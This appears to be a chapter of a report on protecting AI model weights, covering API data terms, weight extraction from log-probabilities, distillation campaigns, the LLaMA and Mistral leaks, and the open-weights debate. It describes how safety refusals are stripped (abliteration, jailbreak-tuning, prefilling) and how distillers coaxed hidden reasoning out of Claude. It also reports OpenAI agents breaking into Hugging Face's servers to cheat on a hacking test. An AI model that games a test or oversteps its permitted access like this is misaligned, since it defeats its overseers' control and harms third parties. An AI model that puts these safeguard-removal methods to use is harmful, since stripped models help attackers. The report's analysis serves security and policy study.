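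A company that uses an API has to show the provider its questions and any attachments. The programmer's company, for example, has sent Anthropic a page of its code. Anthropic says it will not train models on the data stored under its 30-day rule, that it records every time an employee looks at the data, and that it deletes the data after 30 days in almost all cases. Customers can't easily check these promises. The rule also applies to businesses that previously had Anthropic store none of their data. The security blogger's review, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, predicts that some customers in highly regulated industries will leave.

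Filters also block legitimate work. At launch, Fable 5 passed most questions about biology and chemistry to the weaker model. Anthropic says the filters affect less than 5 percent of sessions on average, but a biologist might encounter them every day. The classifier that fixed the Amazon problem also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, which could well include the question about the apostrophe. Anthropic replies that an answer from Opus 4.8 is much better than a refusal, and that it intends to narrow the filters as they improve. Some vetted customers can get exemptions, but a small company with an occasional question about security is unlikely to apply for one.

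Customers who depend on one supplier can lose a model through no fault of their own. Fable 5 was unavailable for nearly three weeks, until 1 July. Anthropic later found that every model it tested, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could produce the same exploit code that Fable 5 had. If so, the order cut customers off from Fable 5 over code that they, or an attacker, could easily have got elsewhere. Anthropic has called for a lasting and transparent process for government involvement in AI releases. Such a process might make sudden orders rarer, but customers would still depend on Anthropic.

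The terms of access can change as well. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it said it would remove the model from its subscription plans after two weeks unless it had enough computing capacity, and would then charge separately for its use. Customers also had no say over the new classifier, and couldn't keep the old one if their software worked better with it. A provider can reasonably answer that it couldn't fix a dangerous fault quickly if every customer had to agree first. Customers can partly protect themselves by making their software work with several suppliers' models, but they have to test it with each one because models respond differently to the same request.

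OpenAI can't remotely switch off the copy of o3 at Los Alamos, but it also can't remotely repair or replace it.

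## What can still be copied through an API

An API keeps the weights on the provider's machines but sends out answers that depend on them. An outsider who collects enough answers might try to calculate the weights or train a different model to answer similarly. Researchers have calculated only a small part of a commercial language model's weights this way. Training one model on another's answers is an ordinary method that some companies now use against their competitors.

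### Calculating weights from outputs

A rival could get the courier firm's whole model with two phone calls. On the first call, the firm quotes 20 minutes for 4 kilometres with 2 stops, and on the second, 13 minutes for 2 kilometres with 2 stops. The extra 2 kilometres take 7 minutes, so a = 3.5 minutes per kilometre. The 2 stops account for the other 6 minutes of the second trip, so b = 3 minutes per stop. If the firm only answered "less than half an hour", many pairs of weights would fit and the rival would learn very little.

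Each token of a language model's text reveals little about its weights. Before each token, the model calculates a score for every token in its vocabulary, which may contain 100,000 of them, but the text shows only the one the server picked. That choice carries at most 17 bits of information. A 2 TB weight file contains 16 trillion bits, so even a perfect method would need almost a trillion tokens to recover them all, and nobody has published such a method.

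Some APIs also gave customers log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities the model calculates from its scores. These precise numbers depend directly on the weights in the model's last layer. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used them to recover that layer from two OpenAI models, ada and babbage.

The last layer turns a list of intermediate results into a much longer list of scores. In babbage, the shorter list had 2,048 numbers, so the scores could vary in only 2,048 independent ways. Once the team had the scores for that many different prompts, the scores for any further prompt were a combination of those it already had. The team learned the length of the shorter list, which OpenAI had never confirmed, by finding the point where this happened. The same data gave the layer's weights, apart from a mixing of its columns that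 nobody can work out from the outputs alone.

OpenAI's API showed log-probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, but it also let customers raise the score of any token they chose. The team could therefore push each token into the top five in turn. This cost about $4 for ada and $12 for babbage. Finding the length of the short list in two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo cost about $200 and $800. The team estimated that extracting the full layers would cost $2,000 and $8,000, but did not do it. OpenAI had approved the experiment and confirmed the results.

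The last layer is a tiny share of a large model. Carlini and colleagues also tested their method on Meta's open model LLaMA 65B, where the layer has 32,000 × 8,192 weights, or about 262 million, which is 0.4 percent of the total. They saw no obvious way to extend the method to earlier layers, because those layers do more than multiply and add.

OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. One defence the paper suggested was to let customers see log-probabilities or adjust scores, but not both in the same request, because having both made the attack ten times cheaper.

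Published attacks have not gone much further since then. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta reported in 2025 that log-probabilities also follow a geometric pattern set by a model's final layers, but they judged it infeasible to extract that pattern from a model of commercial size. Brown and colleagues' 2026 review of model stealing still used extraction of the last layer as its example for language models.

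### Training another model on the answers

In distillation, a company trains its own model, called the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, called the teacher. It doesn't need the teacher's weights to do this.

Suppose the company wants its model to get better at repairing software. It collects thousands of faulty programs and asks the teacher to fix each one. It saves everything the teacher writes along the way and throws out the attempts that don't work. It then trains the student to predict the saved text one token at a time, as in its original training, which makes the student more likely to write what the teacher wrote. After enough examples, the student tends to approach new faults as the teacher would. The company can also have the teacher grade the student's attempts, and train the student to produce more like the ones that score well.

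The student's weights differ from the teacher's, and the student may have far fewer. Techzine's *Distillation is a major issue for AI labs* (2026) traces distillation to Rich Caruana's team in 2006. The best-known early success of the technique was DistilBERT (2019), which was 40 percent smaller than Google's BERT but achieved 97 percent of its performance.

Distillation needs much less data than the weights contain because the student model has already learned language, programming and general knowledge in earlier training, and the teacher's answers mostly show it how to use them. According to the security blogger's review, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful if it gathers roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and they produce a real improvement in areas such as coding or hacking. If each transcript were 100 kilobytes, or about 17,000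 words, 10,000 of them would total 1 GB, which is one two-thousandth of a 2 TB weights file. A cap on outgoing data can't prevent distillation, because the transcripts leave as ordinary answers to customers.

Developers distil their own models to make cheaper versions, and in October 2024 OpenAI gave customers instructions for distilling its models through its API. But most providers of closed models forbid competitors from distilling their models, according to CNN. Elon Musk acknowledged in court that his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent, and said that AI companies generally distil one another's models, according to LawAI, a legal research institute.

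### The campaigns of 2026

Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China. In February 2026, it accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to get around this and collect more than 16 million exchanges, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). In June, Anthropic told two US senators that Alibaba had used another 25,000 accounts to collect 28.8 million exchanges, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba illicitly distilled its models* (2026). In September, Anthropic described further campaigns by seven Chinese companies.

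| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | None | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million, 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (also called Z.ai) | None | Over 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | None | Over 400,000, 20 days in March and April |
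| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count |

The September figures add up to about 190 million exchanges. They overlap with the June figure for Alibaba, which covered late April to early June. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign made nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. It mainly targeted Claude's reasoning, the step-by-step working that a model writes before its answer. Reasoning is especially useful for training because it shows the student how to reach an answer as well as the answer itself.

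The companies usually reached Claude through proxy services, which open accounts with false identities or stolen cards and resell access. Anthropic found one such service running more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixing distillation requests with those of unrelated customers.

Some of the data came from people who didn't know they were using Claude. Anthropic says that Moonshot passed almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude over ten days, presented Claude's answers as Kimi's, and kept at least some of the exchanges for training. DeepSeek did much the same with some users of coding tools. The requests sent to Anthropic, an American company, included working passwords for a Russian government database and footage from a Chinese surveillance system.

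AI companies can also buy conversation logs from proxy services, which often save what their users write and what the model replies. Anthropic says that SenseTime, another Chinese company, bought Claude transcripts from data vendors. It also says that MiniMax set up its own proxy service through a shell company. The service offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, which suggests it was meant to collect their answers. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) points out that this trade is hard to stop because the original conversations can come from legitimate accounts.

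### How solid the accusations are

Anthropic traced the February campaigns through network addresses and details attached to the requests. Some of those details matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and the timing of MiniMax's requests fitted the company's published product plans. But the counts are Anthropic's own, and *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from SCSP, a US think tank that favours stronger protection, describes them as allegations that nobody has independently verified.

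US security agencies support the main accusation. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names six companies, including StepFun, which is not on Anthropic's list. It describes distillation as the core of the companies' development strategy and lists Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models as targets.

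Some of the advisory's details are hard to reconcile with the models' release dates. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3, but these two came out months after the original R1. It also says that Moonshot used significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Fable 5 came out in June 2026 and was unavailable for nearly three weeks, and K3 came out on 16 July. Moonshot had less than four weeks of access before K3's release, so any data from Fable 5 could only have gone into the last stages of training.

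The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Alleges 'Industrial-Scale Distillation Attacks' On Claude By Chinese AI Companies* (2026) found no official reply from DeepSeek, Moonshot or MiniMax the day after the February announcement. The Chinese government did respond to the accusation about K3. CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States*, a translation of the statement, describes it as flatly denying that Chinese companies had distilled US models and arguing that distillation is widespread in both countries.

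The ministry's claim that distillation is common practice has some support. Tom's Hardware cites a South China Morning Post report that the American company Thinking Machines used models including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data. But Moonshot publishes its weights for others to use, and common practice doesn't address Anthropic's complaint, which is about false identities and stolen cards.

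### How much ability the answers transfer

The 97 percent of BERT's performance that DistilBERT kept is a poor guide to how much a company can copy through an API. DistilBERT's developers had BERT's weights and could train on all the probabilities BERT produced, while an API customer usually gets only text. Brown and colleagues cite experiments from 2023 and 2024 in which models distilled through queries typically did much worse than the models they were copying.

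More recent results suggest that distillation works well for particular skills. Anthropic found in its own research that it can bring significant gains in coding, reasoning and tool use, with fewer exchanges than the companies had collected. It can also help a student model acquire dangerous biological or hacking abilities, even when the transcripts contain little about those subjects. Anthropic's explanation is that general reasoning ability carries over from one field to another. The student acquires these abilities without Claude's safeguards. Anthropic has a commercial interest in these conclusions, but it also has unusually good data for testing them.

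Comparing the scores of finished models doesn't show how much of the Chinese models' improvement came from distillation, because Chinese companies also made their own engineering advances during this time. On the index SCSP uses, which the research group Epoch AI compiles from more than 50 tests, the gap between the best American and Chinese models fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, then grew to about 9 by November 2025. In a later comparison, Fable 5 scored 163 and K3 scored 158. The gap widened during 2025 even though the agencies say the campaigns were under way, so distillation was evidently not enough to keep up.

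### Making the answers less useful

Providers first try to find the distillers' accounts. Anthropic looks for signs such as tens of thousands of near-identical requests from hundreds of accounts, and tries to link the accounts to one organisation so that it can ban them together. It can also demand proof of identity. These measures slow the distillers down and raise their expenses, but the distillers adapt. When Anthropic banned one group of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second group.

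A second approach is to give customers less to learn from. Since Claude Opus 4, Anthropic has by default shown only a summary of the model's reasoning, but DeepSeek and Moonshot found ways to make Claude reproduce the full reasoning. Another company tried more than 12,000 differently worded requests. Claude rejected the great majority, but the company used the few that worked in a larger campaign. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic stopped new API accounts from editing the earlier parts of a conversation, which is a common step in such attacks.

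Models also output some of their reasoning while they work. An agent repairing a program might run a test, write a few sentences about what went wrong, and then open another file. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* calls these passages connector text and says that a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, now rewrites those between 50 and 500 tokens long as shorter paraphrases before the customer sees them.

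To measure the effect of summaries and paraphrases, Anthropic trained student models on transcripts from its live service. The defences clearly reduced their gains on coding and hacking tests, but the results for biology were mixed. Anthropic calls the defences "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to get around them. In mid-July 2026 the paraphrasing applied only to Fable 5, so the older Opus models, which most of the September campaigns targeted, still returned these passages unchanged.

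Unlike account checks, summaries and paraphrases also make bought transcripts less useful, because every customer gets the altered text. Their main drawback is that legitimate customers get it too, so a programmer who wants to know why an agent deleted a file has less information. This is a loss thezvi accepts in order to prevent distillation.

The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend going further and subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. Techzine reports that Fable 5 already conceals its real approach and is deliberately unhelpful when it detects attempted distillation. Altering answers is riskier than refusing, because a wrongly suspected honest customer might unknowingly rely on a worse answer.

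### Is it still worth guarding the weights?

If competitors can learn so much from a model's answers, a developer might question the expense of guarding its weights. That doubt is partly justified for a model that anyone can pay to use. At 500 words each, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would total about 100 billion tokens. Even at Fable 5's price of $50 per million output tokens, they would cost about $5 million, which is little for a company that spends billions on AI.

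But besides the answers, the company needs a strong student model and the accelerators and staff to train it. Moonshot has all of these, while a criminal group doesn't. The same group could run stolen weights on a rented server. The need for these resources protects the public only for a while, because Moonshot publishes its models. Criminals who could never have trained K3 can download it, along with whatever it learned from Claude.

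Distillation also takes time. MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release, but it still had to train on what it collected. A thief who copied the weights could have the complete model immediately, possibly before its release.

A distiller can only copy a model it can query. Anthropic had seen no distillation attempts against Claude Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which are closed to the general public. Fable 5 is sold to the public, but its filters block much of what a distiller might want. Zhipu tried to copy Fable 5's hacking skills and eventually gave up. Anthropic's internal Model 2 has no outside users, so theft of the weights is a far more serious threat to it than distillation. The case for guarding weights is therefore strongest for unreleased models and for the first months after a release.

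The August Risk Report warns that better API defences may encourage theft, because they make distillation harder without making the weights harder to steal. Some companies that once found it easier to distil might then decide that theft is worth the risk.

The reasoning is sound, but the effect may be delayed. When Fable 5's filters got in its way, Zhipu switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model, because its staff thought their safeguards were weaker. As long as a good model with weaker defences is available, distillers have an easier option than breaking into a data centre. They should become more tempted to steal weights as more providers tighten their APIs and fewer such models remain.

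It would also grow most among well-funded companies, some of which might get government help. The NSA, CISA and the FBI believe that the Chinese government probably knows about the distillation campaigns, though this doesn't mean it takes part in them. A developer that makes its API harder to copy from therefore needs to protect its weights better at the same time.

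## What changes when many parties hold the weights

A developer can share its weights without publishing them by giving copies to chosen recipients, such as researchers, large customers and government agencies, on condition that they keep the file secret. The aim is to give honest people the model while keeping it from dangerous ones. But every extra copy makes the file less likely to stay secret, so a developer that shares widely may end up supplying the people it wanted to exclude.

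Each holder has its own staff, servers and backups, and a thief needs only one copy. The developer can ask a holder to delete its copy at the end of a project, but it can't check that no other copy exists. A leak is permanent because the developer can't recall a file that strangers have downloaded.

Each holder also decides what happens to the safeguards on its copy. In 2025 Anthropic aimed to reinforce its API's filters against a newly discovered jailbreak within days to weeks. If 100 organisations held the weights, each would have to install the fix itself. Even if each had an independent 95 percent chance of doing so within a month, the chance that all 100 would do so is about 0.6 percent.

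Many recipients couldn't use the file. A university department that can't afford a server with eight current accelerators gains nothing from holding a model the size of Kimi K3, but a thief who copies the file from the department can rent such a server.

### The arithmetic of many holders

The earlier calculation for 30 sites also applies to holders. If each of n holders independently has a 1 percent chance of leaking the weights in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year is 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

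| Holders | Chance of a leak within one year | Within five years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% |
| 10 | 10% | 39% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

Nobody has good figures for the real rate. The five-year column matters less for a model that is valuable only for a commercial lead, which may last a few months, than for one that could help someone make a biological weapon, because that ability doesn't go out of date as quickly.

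Real holders, like sites, share software and cloud companies, so the table may overstate the chance of a leak. In the extreme case, all 100 holders run the same program and can leak only through a flaw in it. They would then leak together or not at all, and the chance of a leak would be 1 percent a year instead of 63 percent.

Having many holders helps attackers, because a criminal group that fails to break into one can try the next, and it will usually start with whichever looks easiest. Holders also differ in how well they protect themselves. If 99 of them each have a 0.1 percent chance of a leak and the last has a 20 percent chance, the chance of at least one leak is about 28 percent. Halving the risk at all 99 careful holders would reduce that only to 24 percent, while bringing the careless one up to their standard would reduce it to less than 10 percent.

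A developer at SL3 on RAND's scale that gives a copy to a company at SL1 undoes most of its own security work, because a competent professional can now steal the model from the company. The developer has little power to prevent this because it doesn't run the company's servers, though it can write security rules into a contract and inspect the servers.

The table counts organisations, but one person may be enough to cause a leak. If 20 employees at each of ten holders can copy the file, 200 people have to be honest and careful. The leaks of Meta's and Mistral's models each began with one person who had access.

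### Meta's LLaMA

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, and invited researchers to apply for the weights. Meta approved applicants case by case, according to Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*. Applicants could come from universities, governments, civil society groups or industry laboratories, and the licence did not allow commercial use.

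About a week after applications opened, someone posted a link to the whole set on 4chan, an anonymous message board. The link used BitTorrent, which has people who download a file pass pieces of it to one another, so there is no central server to shut down.

According to Shawn Presser, an AI researcher who posts online as shawwn, his BitTorrent download was going to take more than 16 hours. While he waited, he looked through the pieces that had already arrived and found the personal download link that Meta had sent to the leaker. The link still worked, and it let him download directly from Meta at 220 megabytes per second. He was using the model within about half an hour, and he told everyone about the link.

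Meta shut the link off within two hours. Ninety minutes later, Presser had put up his own copy. Hosting companies usually charge for each gigabyte downloaded, which makes it expensive to give away a large model, so he used one that doesn't charge for outgoing data. He assumed that thousands of people then downloaded LLaMA.

The four models have a total of 118 billion parameters, or about 236 GB at 16 bits per parameter. A 2 TB file would have taken about two and a half hours over Meta's link and nearly six days at the speed of Presser's BitTorrent download. Once a frontier model is on the open internet, its size would delay downloads but not prevent them.

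Meta asked websites to remove copies. GitHub, a site for sharing code, took at least one offline, and the head of Hugging Face warned users against uploading the weights. None of this affected the copies already circulating on BitTorrent. Presser thought Meta could easily identify the leaker, because it had generated a separate link for each approved recipient, but doing so would not have restored Meta's control over the weights.

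Meta's LLaMA had few safeguards to begin with. In a letter to Mark Zuckerberg, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley pointed out that LLaMA would write a note from someone posing as a son in financial trouble, but ChatGPT refused (U.S. Senate, 2023). They asked how many researchers Meta had approved, how it had vetted them, and whether it had considered offering an API instead. They also argued that Meta should have known the model would spread.

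Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, thought the leak had left Meta "in the worst place of all", as CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* reports. Most of the public still had no authorised access, while anyone with bad intentions could get the model, so the limits on access now mainly affected people who respected them.

After the leak, Meta shared its weights more widely. It later reported more than 100,000 requests for access to LLaMA, and in July 2023 it made the next version, Llama 2, free for anyone to download. The known harm from LLaMA was modest, partly because the model was weak by later standards, so the leak is better evidence of how fast weights can spread than of how much damage they do.

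### Mistral's early customers

The French company Mistral shared its model with far fewer recipients. Around 28 January 2024, a user called Miqu Dev uploaded the model miqu-1-70b to Hugging Face, and someone posted a link on 4chan the same day. VentureBeat reports that users suspected the model came from Mistral because it used the same prompt format, and that it scored close to GPT-4 on one test.

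Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed the leak within days. Mistral had retrained Meta's Llama 2 to start working quickly with a few customers, and an "over-enthusiastic employee" of one of those customers had leaked the retrained model. The leaked copy was quantized and watermarked. Mensch did not say whether the watermark had led Mistral to the customer.

Mensch proposed an edit to the model's page suggesting that the uploader "might consider attribution", rather than demanding that Hugging Face remove the files. Users in the discussion there, also titled *Might consider attribution*, had already converted the weights back to 16 bits several times. The conversion makes the model easier to train further, but it doesn't restore the precision lost in quantization. One user was running the model on a $30-a-month rented server with no accelerator. Some asked Mistral to release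 the original 16-bit weights as well, while another was furious that people were making demands about a stolen model.

Mensch could be relaxed about the leak. He called the model old, Mistral had already made better ones, and the company had built its reputation on publishing weights. He would have had much less reason to joke if the leaked model could write working exploits.

The two leaks alone can't show how likely a typical holder is to leak, since they leave out the holders that didn't. Several arrangements have no known leak, including Claude's deployment on three companies' clouds and o3's at Los Alamos. These hosts have large security teams and much to lose, while Meta's applicants included individual researchers whose employers may never have thought about protecting a model. Mistral's case also shows that limiting the number of recipients is not enough if the developer can't control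 what the recipients' employees do.

### Removing the safeguards

Anyone who steals a model or downloads a leaked one will probably want to remove its refusals. As mentioned earlier, Lermen and colleagues undid a model's safety training for under $200 by training it further, and newer methods work without any further training.

The most popular method is abliteration. Suppose the courier firm won't carry fireworks, so it has added a third term to its formula: 10,000 × fireworks, where fireworks is 1 if the parcel contains any and 0 if it doesn't. A delivery that would take 20 minutes now gets an estimate of 10,020, which the firm uses to turn the customer away. Someone who holds the weights can change the 10,000 to zero. The formula then gives 20 minutes again, and its estimates for other parcels don't change.

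Someone who has a language model's weights can remove most of its refusals, usually with little effect on its other abilities, even though no single weight controls refusing. They run the model on many harmful requests and many harmless ones, average the intermediate results for each group, and subtract one average from the other. The difference is often a fairly consistent pattern that leads the model to refuse. They then edit the weights so that the layers no longer produce this pattern.

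A search for "abliterated" on Hugging Face lists more than 8,000 models, according to CBS News. Peter Garraghan, whose company Mindgard tests AI systems, said every open-weight model has an abliterated version. So people who lack the skill to remove a model's safeguards can download a version from someone who has already removed them.

Researchers have tried to make safeguards harder to remove, mostly by training models to resist further training or to become useless if someone attempts it. *TamperBench* (2026) tested such defences against a common set of attacks and found that the defences largely failed. The most damaging attack was usually jailbreak-tuning, in which an attacker trains the model to obey requests worded as jailbreaks.

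*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) identifies a more basic weakness in defences that suppress answers but leave the harmful knowledge in the weights. Such a defence may stop an attacker from retraining the model but still fail against abliteration or prefilling, in which the attacker writes the first few words of a compliant answer and lets the model continue. Rehearsing abliteration during safety training made abliteration and hostile retraining less successful, but the knowledge remained in the weights, where a better attack could expose it.

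Developers can instead keep dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start by filtering its training data. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested this approach on material relevant to biological threats. The filtered models' scores on tests of such knowledge stayed low through up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of hostile training, more than comparable studies had tried. This is the best evidence so far that a developer can build a lasting safeguard into the weights.

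Filtering has limits. Someone with the missing documents can give them to the model to read. A well-funded attacker can train the model on more than the 300 million tokens the researchers used, which is very little compared with the trillions in a large model's original training. Hacking knowledge would also be harder to filter out, because much of it is ordinary programming.

Safeguards matter more as models grow. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues compared models with and without their safeguards at sizes from 0.5 to 405 billion parameters. In both biochemistry and hacking, removing the safeguards increased dangerous ability more in larger models. Small models have few dangerous abilities to suppress, so removing the safeguards makes little difference.

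### What GLM-5.2 would do unaltered

Some open-weight models need little tampering before they will help with harmful tasks. In 2026 the safety nonprofit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai (Zhipu). The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the model refused none of the hacking tasks or the biology tasks that could serve harmful ends. SaferAI used the model through an API and did not alter its weights, so the test measured the model's ordinary behaviour rather than how easily someone could strip its safeguards.

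The US government's AI testing centre, CAISI, got a more mixed result when it ran the weights on its own servers. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the model refused most of 30 hacking requests that stated a malicious purpose, even when the testers added a known jailbreak. But it refused none of ten tasks that involved building an exploit for a known flaw but showed no sign of malice. A real attacker would also leave out the malicious purpose. The wording of the requests may explain much of the difference from SaferAI's finding.

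CAISI also warns that its results are a lower bound on the risk, because it tested the model with its refusals intact and anyone with the weights can remove them. It rated GLM-5.2's hacking ability as similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. On the exploit-building test, GLM-5.2 earned 21 percent of the available points and Claude Mythos Preview earned 57 percent. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute found a similar lag. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4 Pro matched closed models from four to seven months earlier, whereas the lag was six to ten months for most of 2025.

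### The case for open weights

The strongest arguments for giving more people the weights come from supporters of publishing them. In July 2026 the success of Kimi K3 alarmed American AI companies, and the Trump administration considered acting against open models, possibly by sanctioning Chinese developers accused of distillation, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). On 24 July, Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang posted an open letter urging the government not to restrict open weights. The letter had the backing of 25 companies that day, according to Fortune (2026), and of more than 270 by 3 August.

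*Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a signed statement on Microsoft's website, first argues that open weights spread the benefits of AI. A start-up or university can build on an advanced model without paying to train one, and can use a small, cheap model for routine work. Open weights also create competition, both among the companies that make models and among those that run them. For example, several cloud companies rent out servers for K3, so a customer who dislikes one can move to another.

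Holding the weights also gives users more control. A hospital that holds a model can adapt it to its own records without sending them to anyone, and can keep the improved version even if the developer goes out of business or changes its terms. API customers can lose access, as Claude Fable 5's users did when Anthropic had to withdraw it for nearly three weeks.

The letter's signatories also argue that if a few companies control the best models, those companies decide who may use an important technology and for what. A break-in or mistake at one of them can affect everyone who depends on it, and the signatories call these companies "single points of failure". It is also much easier for governments to pressure a handful of companies than thousands of holders.

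Finally, the signatories argue that openness improves safety because many independent teams can examine an open model, find its weaknesses and develop safeguards. They say closed models can fail in ways that outsiders can't detect. CAISI's test of GLM-5.2 supports their argument. CAISI staff downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on their own machines, so they didn't need Z.ai's cooperation and Z.ai couldn't change the model during the test.

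The letter's signatories acknowledge that developers cannot control weights once they are released, and that modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse. But they argue that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of comparable ability.

Many of the companies that signed the letter would profit from open weights. Nvidia sells chips to people who run their own models, and Microsoft rents them servers. But Google and OpenAI, which make money from closed models, also signed, so the letter is harder to dismiss as self-interest.

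### Hugging Face's investigation

OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face earlier that month, which provided a practical example for the letter's argument about defence. According to OpenAI, the agents were taking a test of hacking skills called ExploitGym when they got onto the internet, guessed that Hugging Face might have the solutions, and broke into its servers to cheat.

Hugging Face didn't know this when it began to investigate. It had a log of more than 17,000 actions by the attacker and wanted AI agents to work out what had happened. This meant sending a model many real attack commands, and Claude Opus and Fable refused much of the work, according to Fortune (2026).

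The team ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines instead. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company's AI agents did in hours what would usually take days. Running the model locally also kept the attacker's data, including the passwords and keys in it, within Hugging Face's systems.

A provider could have solved the first problem by exempting Hugging Face from some filters, but probably not quickly enough during an attack. Hugging Face would also still have had to send the sensitive data to another company. It advises defenders to have a capable model tested and ready on their own hardware before they need it. Hugging Face's business depends on open models, but it said the incident is not an argument against safeguards on hosted ones.

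The incident is good evidence that defenders benefit from open-weight models, but it doesn't show that they need the weights of the most capable closed models. GLM-5.2 was good enough for this investigation, and anyone could already download it.

### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic did not sign the letter. On 27 July its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a reply denying that the company had ever called for a ban on open-weight models. He described open-weight models without dangerous capabilities as a public good, and agreed with the letter that they widen access, give customers more control and increase competition for at least some uses.

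Amodei's main worry was that an authoritarian government might build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for military superiority or repression. He argued that this danger doesn't depend on whether the weights are public, and that the most dangerous model might be one that a government trained in secret. He also worried that people could use capable models for cyberattacks or biological attacks. He thought open-weight models might be riskier here, because it is very difficult to add guardrails or monitor their use, and nobody can withdraw them.

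Even so, he thought there was no point in stopping American businesses from using Chinese open-weight models, since the people planning such attacks are unlikely to be legitimate businesses. He called instead for stricter controls on chip sales to China, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. He acknowledged that the testing would have to be global to work, and thought China might cooperate because it also has reason to fear biological weapons.

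Amodei disagreed with the letter that wide access favours defenders. He feared that in biology, a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a vaccine would take years. Defenders may do better in computing, where a company can usually fix a software flaw much faster than anyone can develop a vaccine. But many organisations are slow to install fixes, so attackers can have the advantage there too.

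Anthropic has its own commercial interest, since it sells access to closed models that compete with free ones. Its proposal would still allow the release of open models that pass the tests. The letter's signatories also favour testing, but they want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". That standard is reasonable for a model on an API, which the provider can fix or withdraw after the first serious incident. It is much riskier for published weights, because the developer can't take them back after someone has demonstrated the harm.

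### Publishing a model or sharing a secret

The calculation about many holders does not apply to a model that its developer means to publish, because the developer has accepted that anyone, including criminals, will have the file. The important questions are how dangerous the model is with its safeguards removed and how much it adds to the abilities of models that people can already download. *Beyond the Binary* therefore proposes several tiers of release and bases a model's openness on the developer's risk assessment.

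In August 2026, Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of its next model, GLM-5.3, by two weeks to test and strengthen its controls, because it had found the model so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai let vetted security partners examine the model during the delay, then released all 320 billion parameters under a permissive licence. At 4 bits each, the parameters take up about 160 GB, which fits on a single large accelerator.

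The delay gave defenders a short head start, but once it ended, Z.ai had no more control over GLM-5.3 than over any other published model. OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using the models that are best at hacking, and can revoke their access later. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, publicly warned about open-weight models that are good at hacking three days after Z.ai's announcement, although OpenAI had signed the July letter.

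If the weights of GLM-5.3 had leaked during those two weeks, defenders would have lost two weeks at most. A leak would be far more serious if the developer had decided never to publish the model because it could help someone make a biological weapon. Sharing such a model with 100 holders would bring few of the benefits of publication, since most researchers, businesses and defenders still couldn't use it. But if each holder had a 1 percent chance of leaking the weights within a year, they would more likely than not become public in that time. A developer considering sharing a model this widely should first ask whether it would be willing to publish the weights itself.

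## Who needs more than an API, and what they can be given

An API that returns only text is enough for most customers, but not for the researchers who build a model, the auditors who check a developer's statements about it, or an agency whose computers have no outside connection. Very few of them need a copy of the weights, though.

### The developer's own staff

Researchers at an AI company compare versions of a model saved during training, retrain it on new data, run it with its filters off and study its internal workings. The API offered to customers supports little of this, but an internal service can do it without letting the researchers copy the weights. To retrain a model, a researcher gives the service the training data and settings. The service loads the weights, trains the model, saves the new version beside the old one and returns the test scores.

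A few engineers need more than an API to install a new model on the inference servers, adapt it to another type of chip, or find out why a file is damaged. RAND (2024) advised developers to keep all copies of their weights on a limited number of monitored systems, authorise fewer people to access them, and harden the interfaces everyone else uses. None of these measures was widely used at the time, though RAND thought developers could adopt them within a year.

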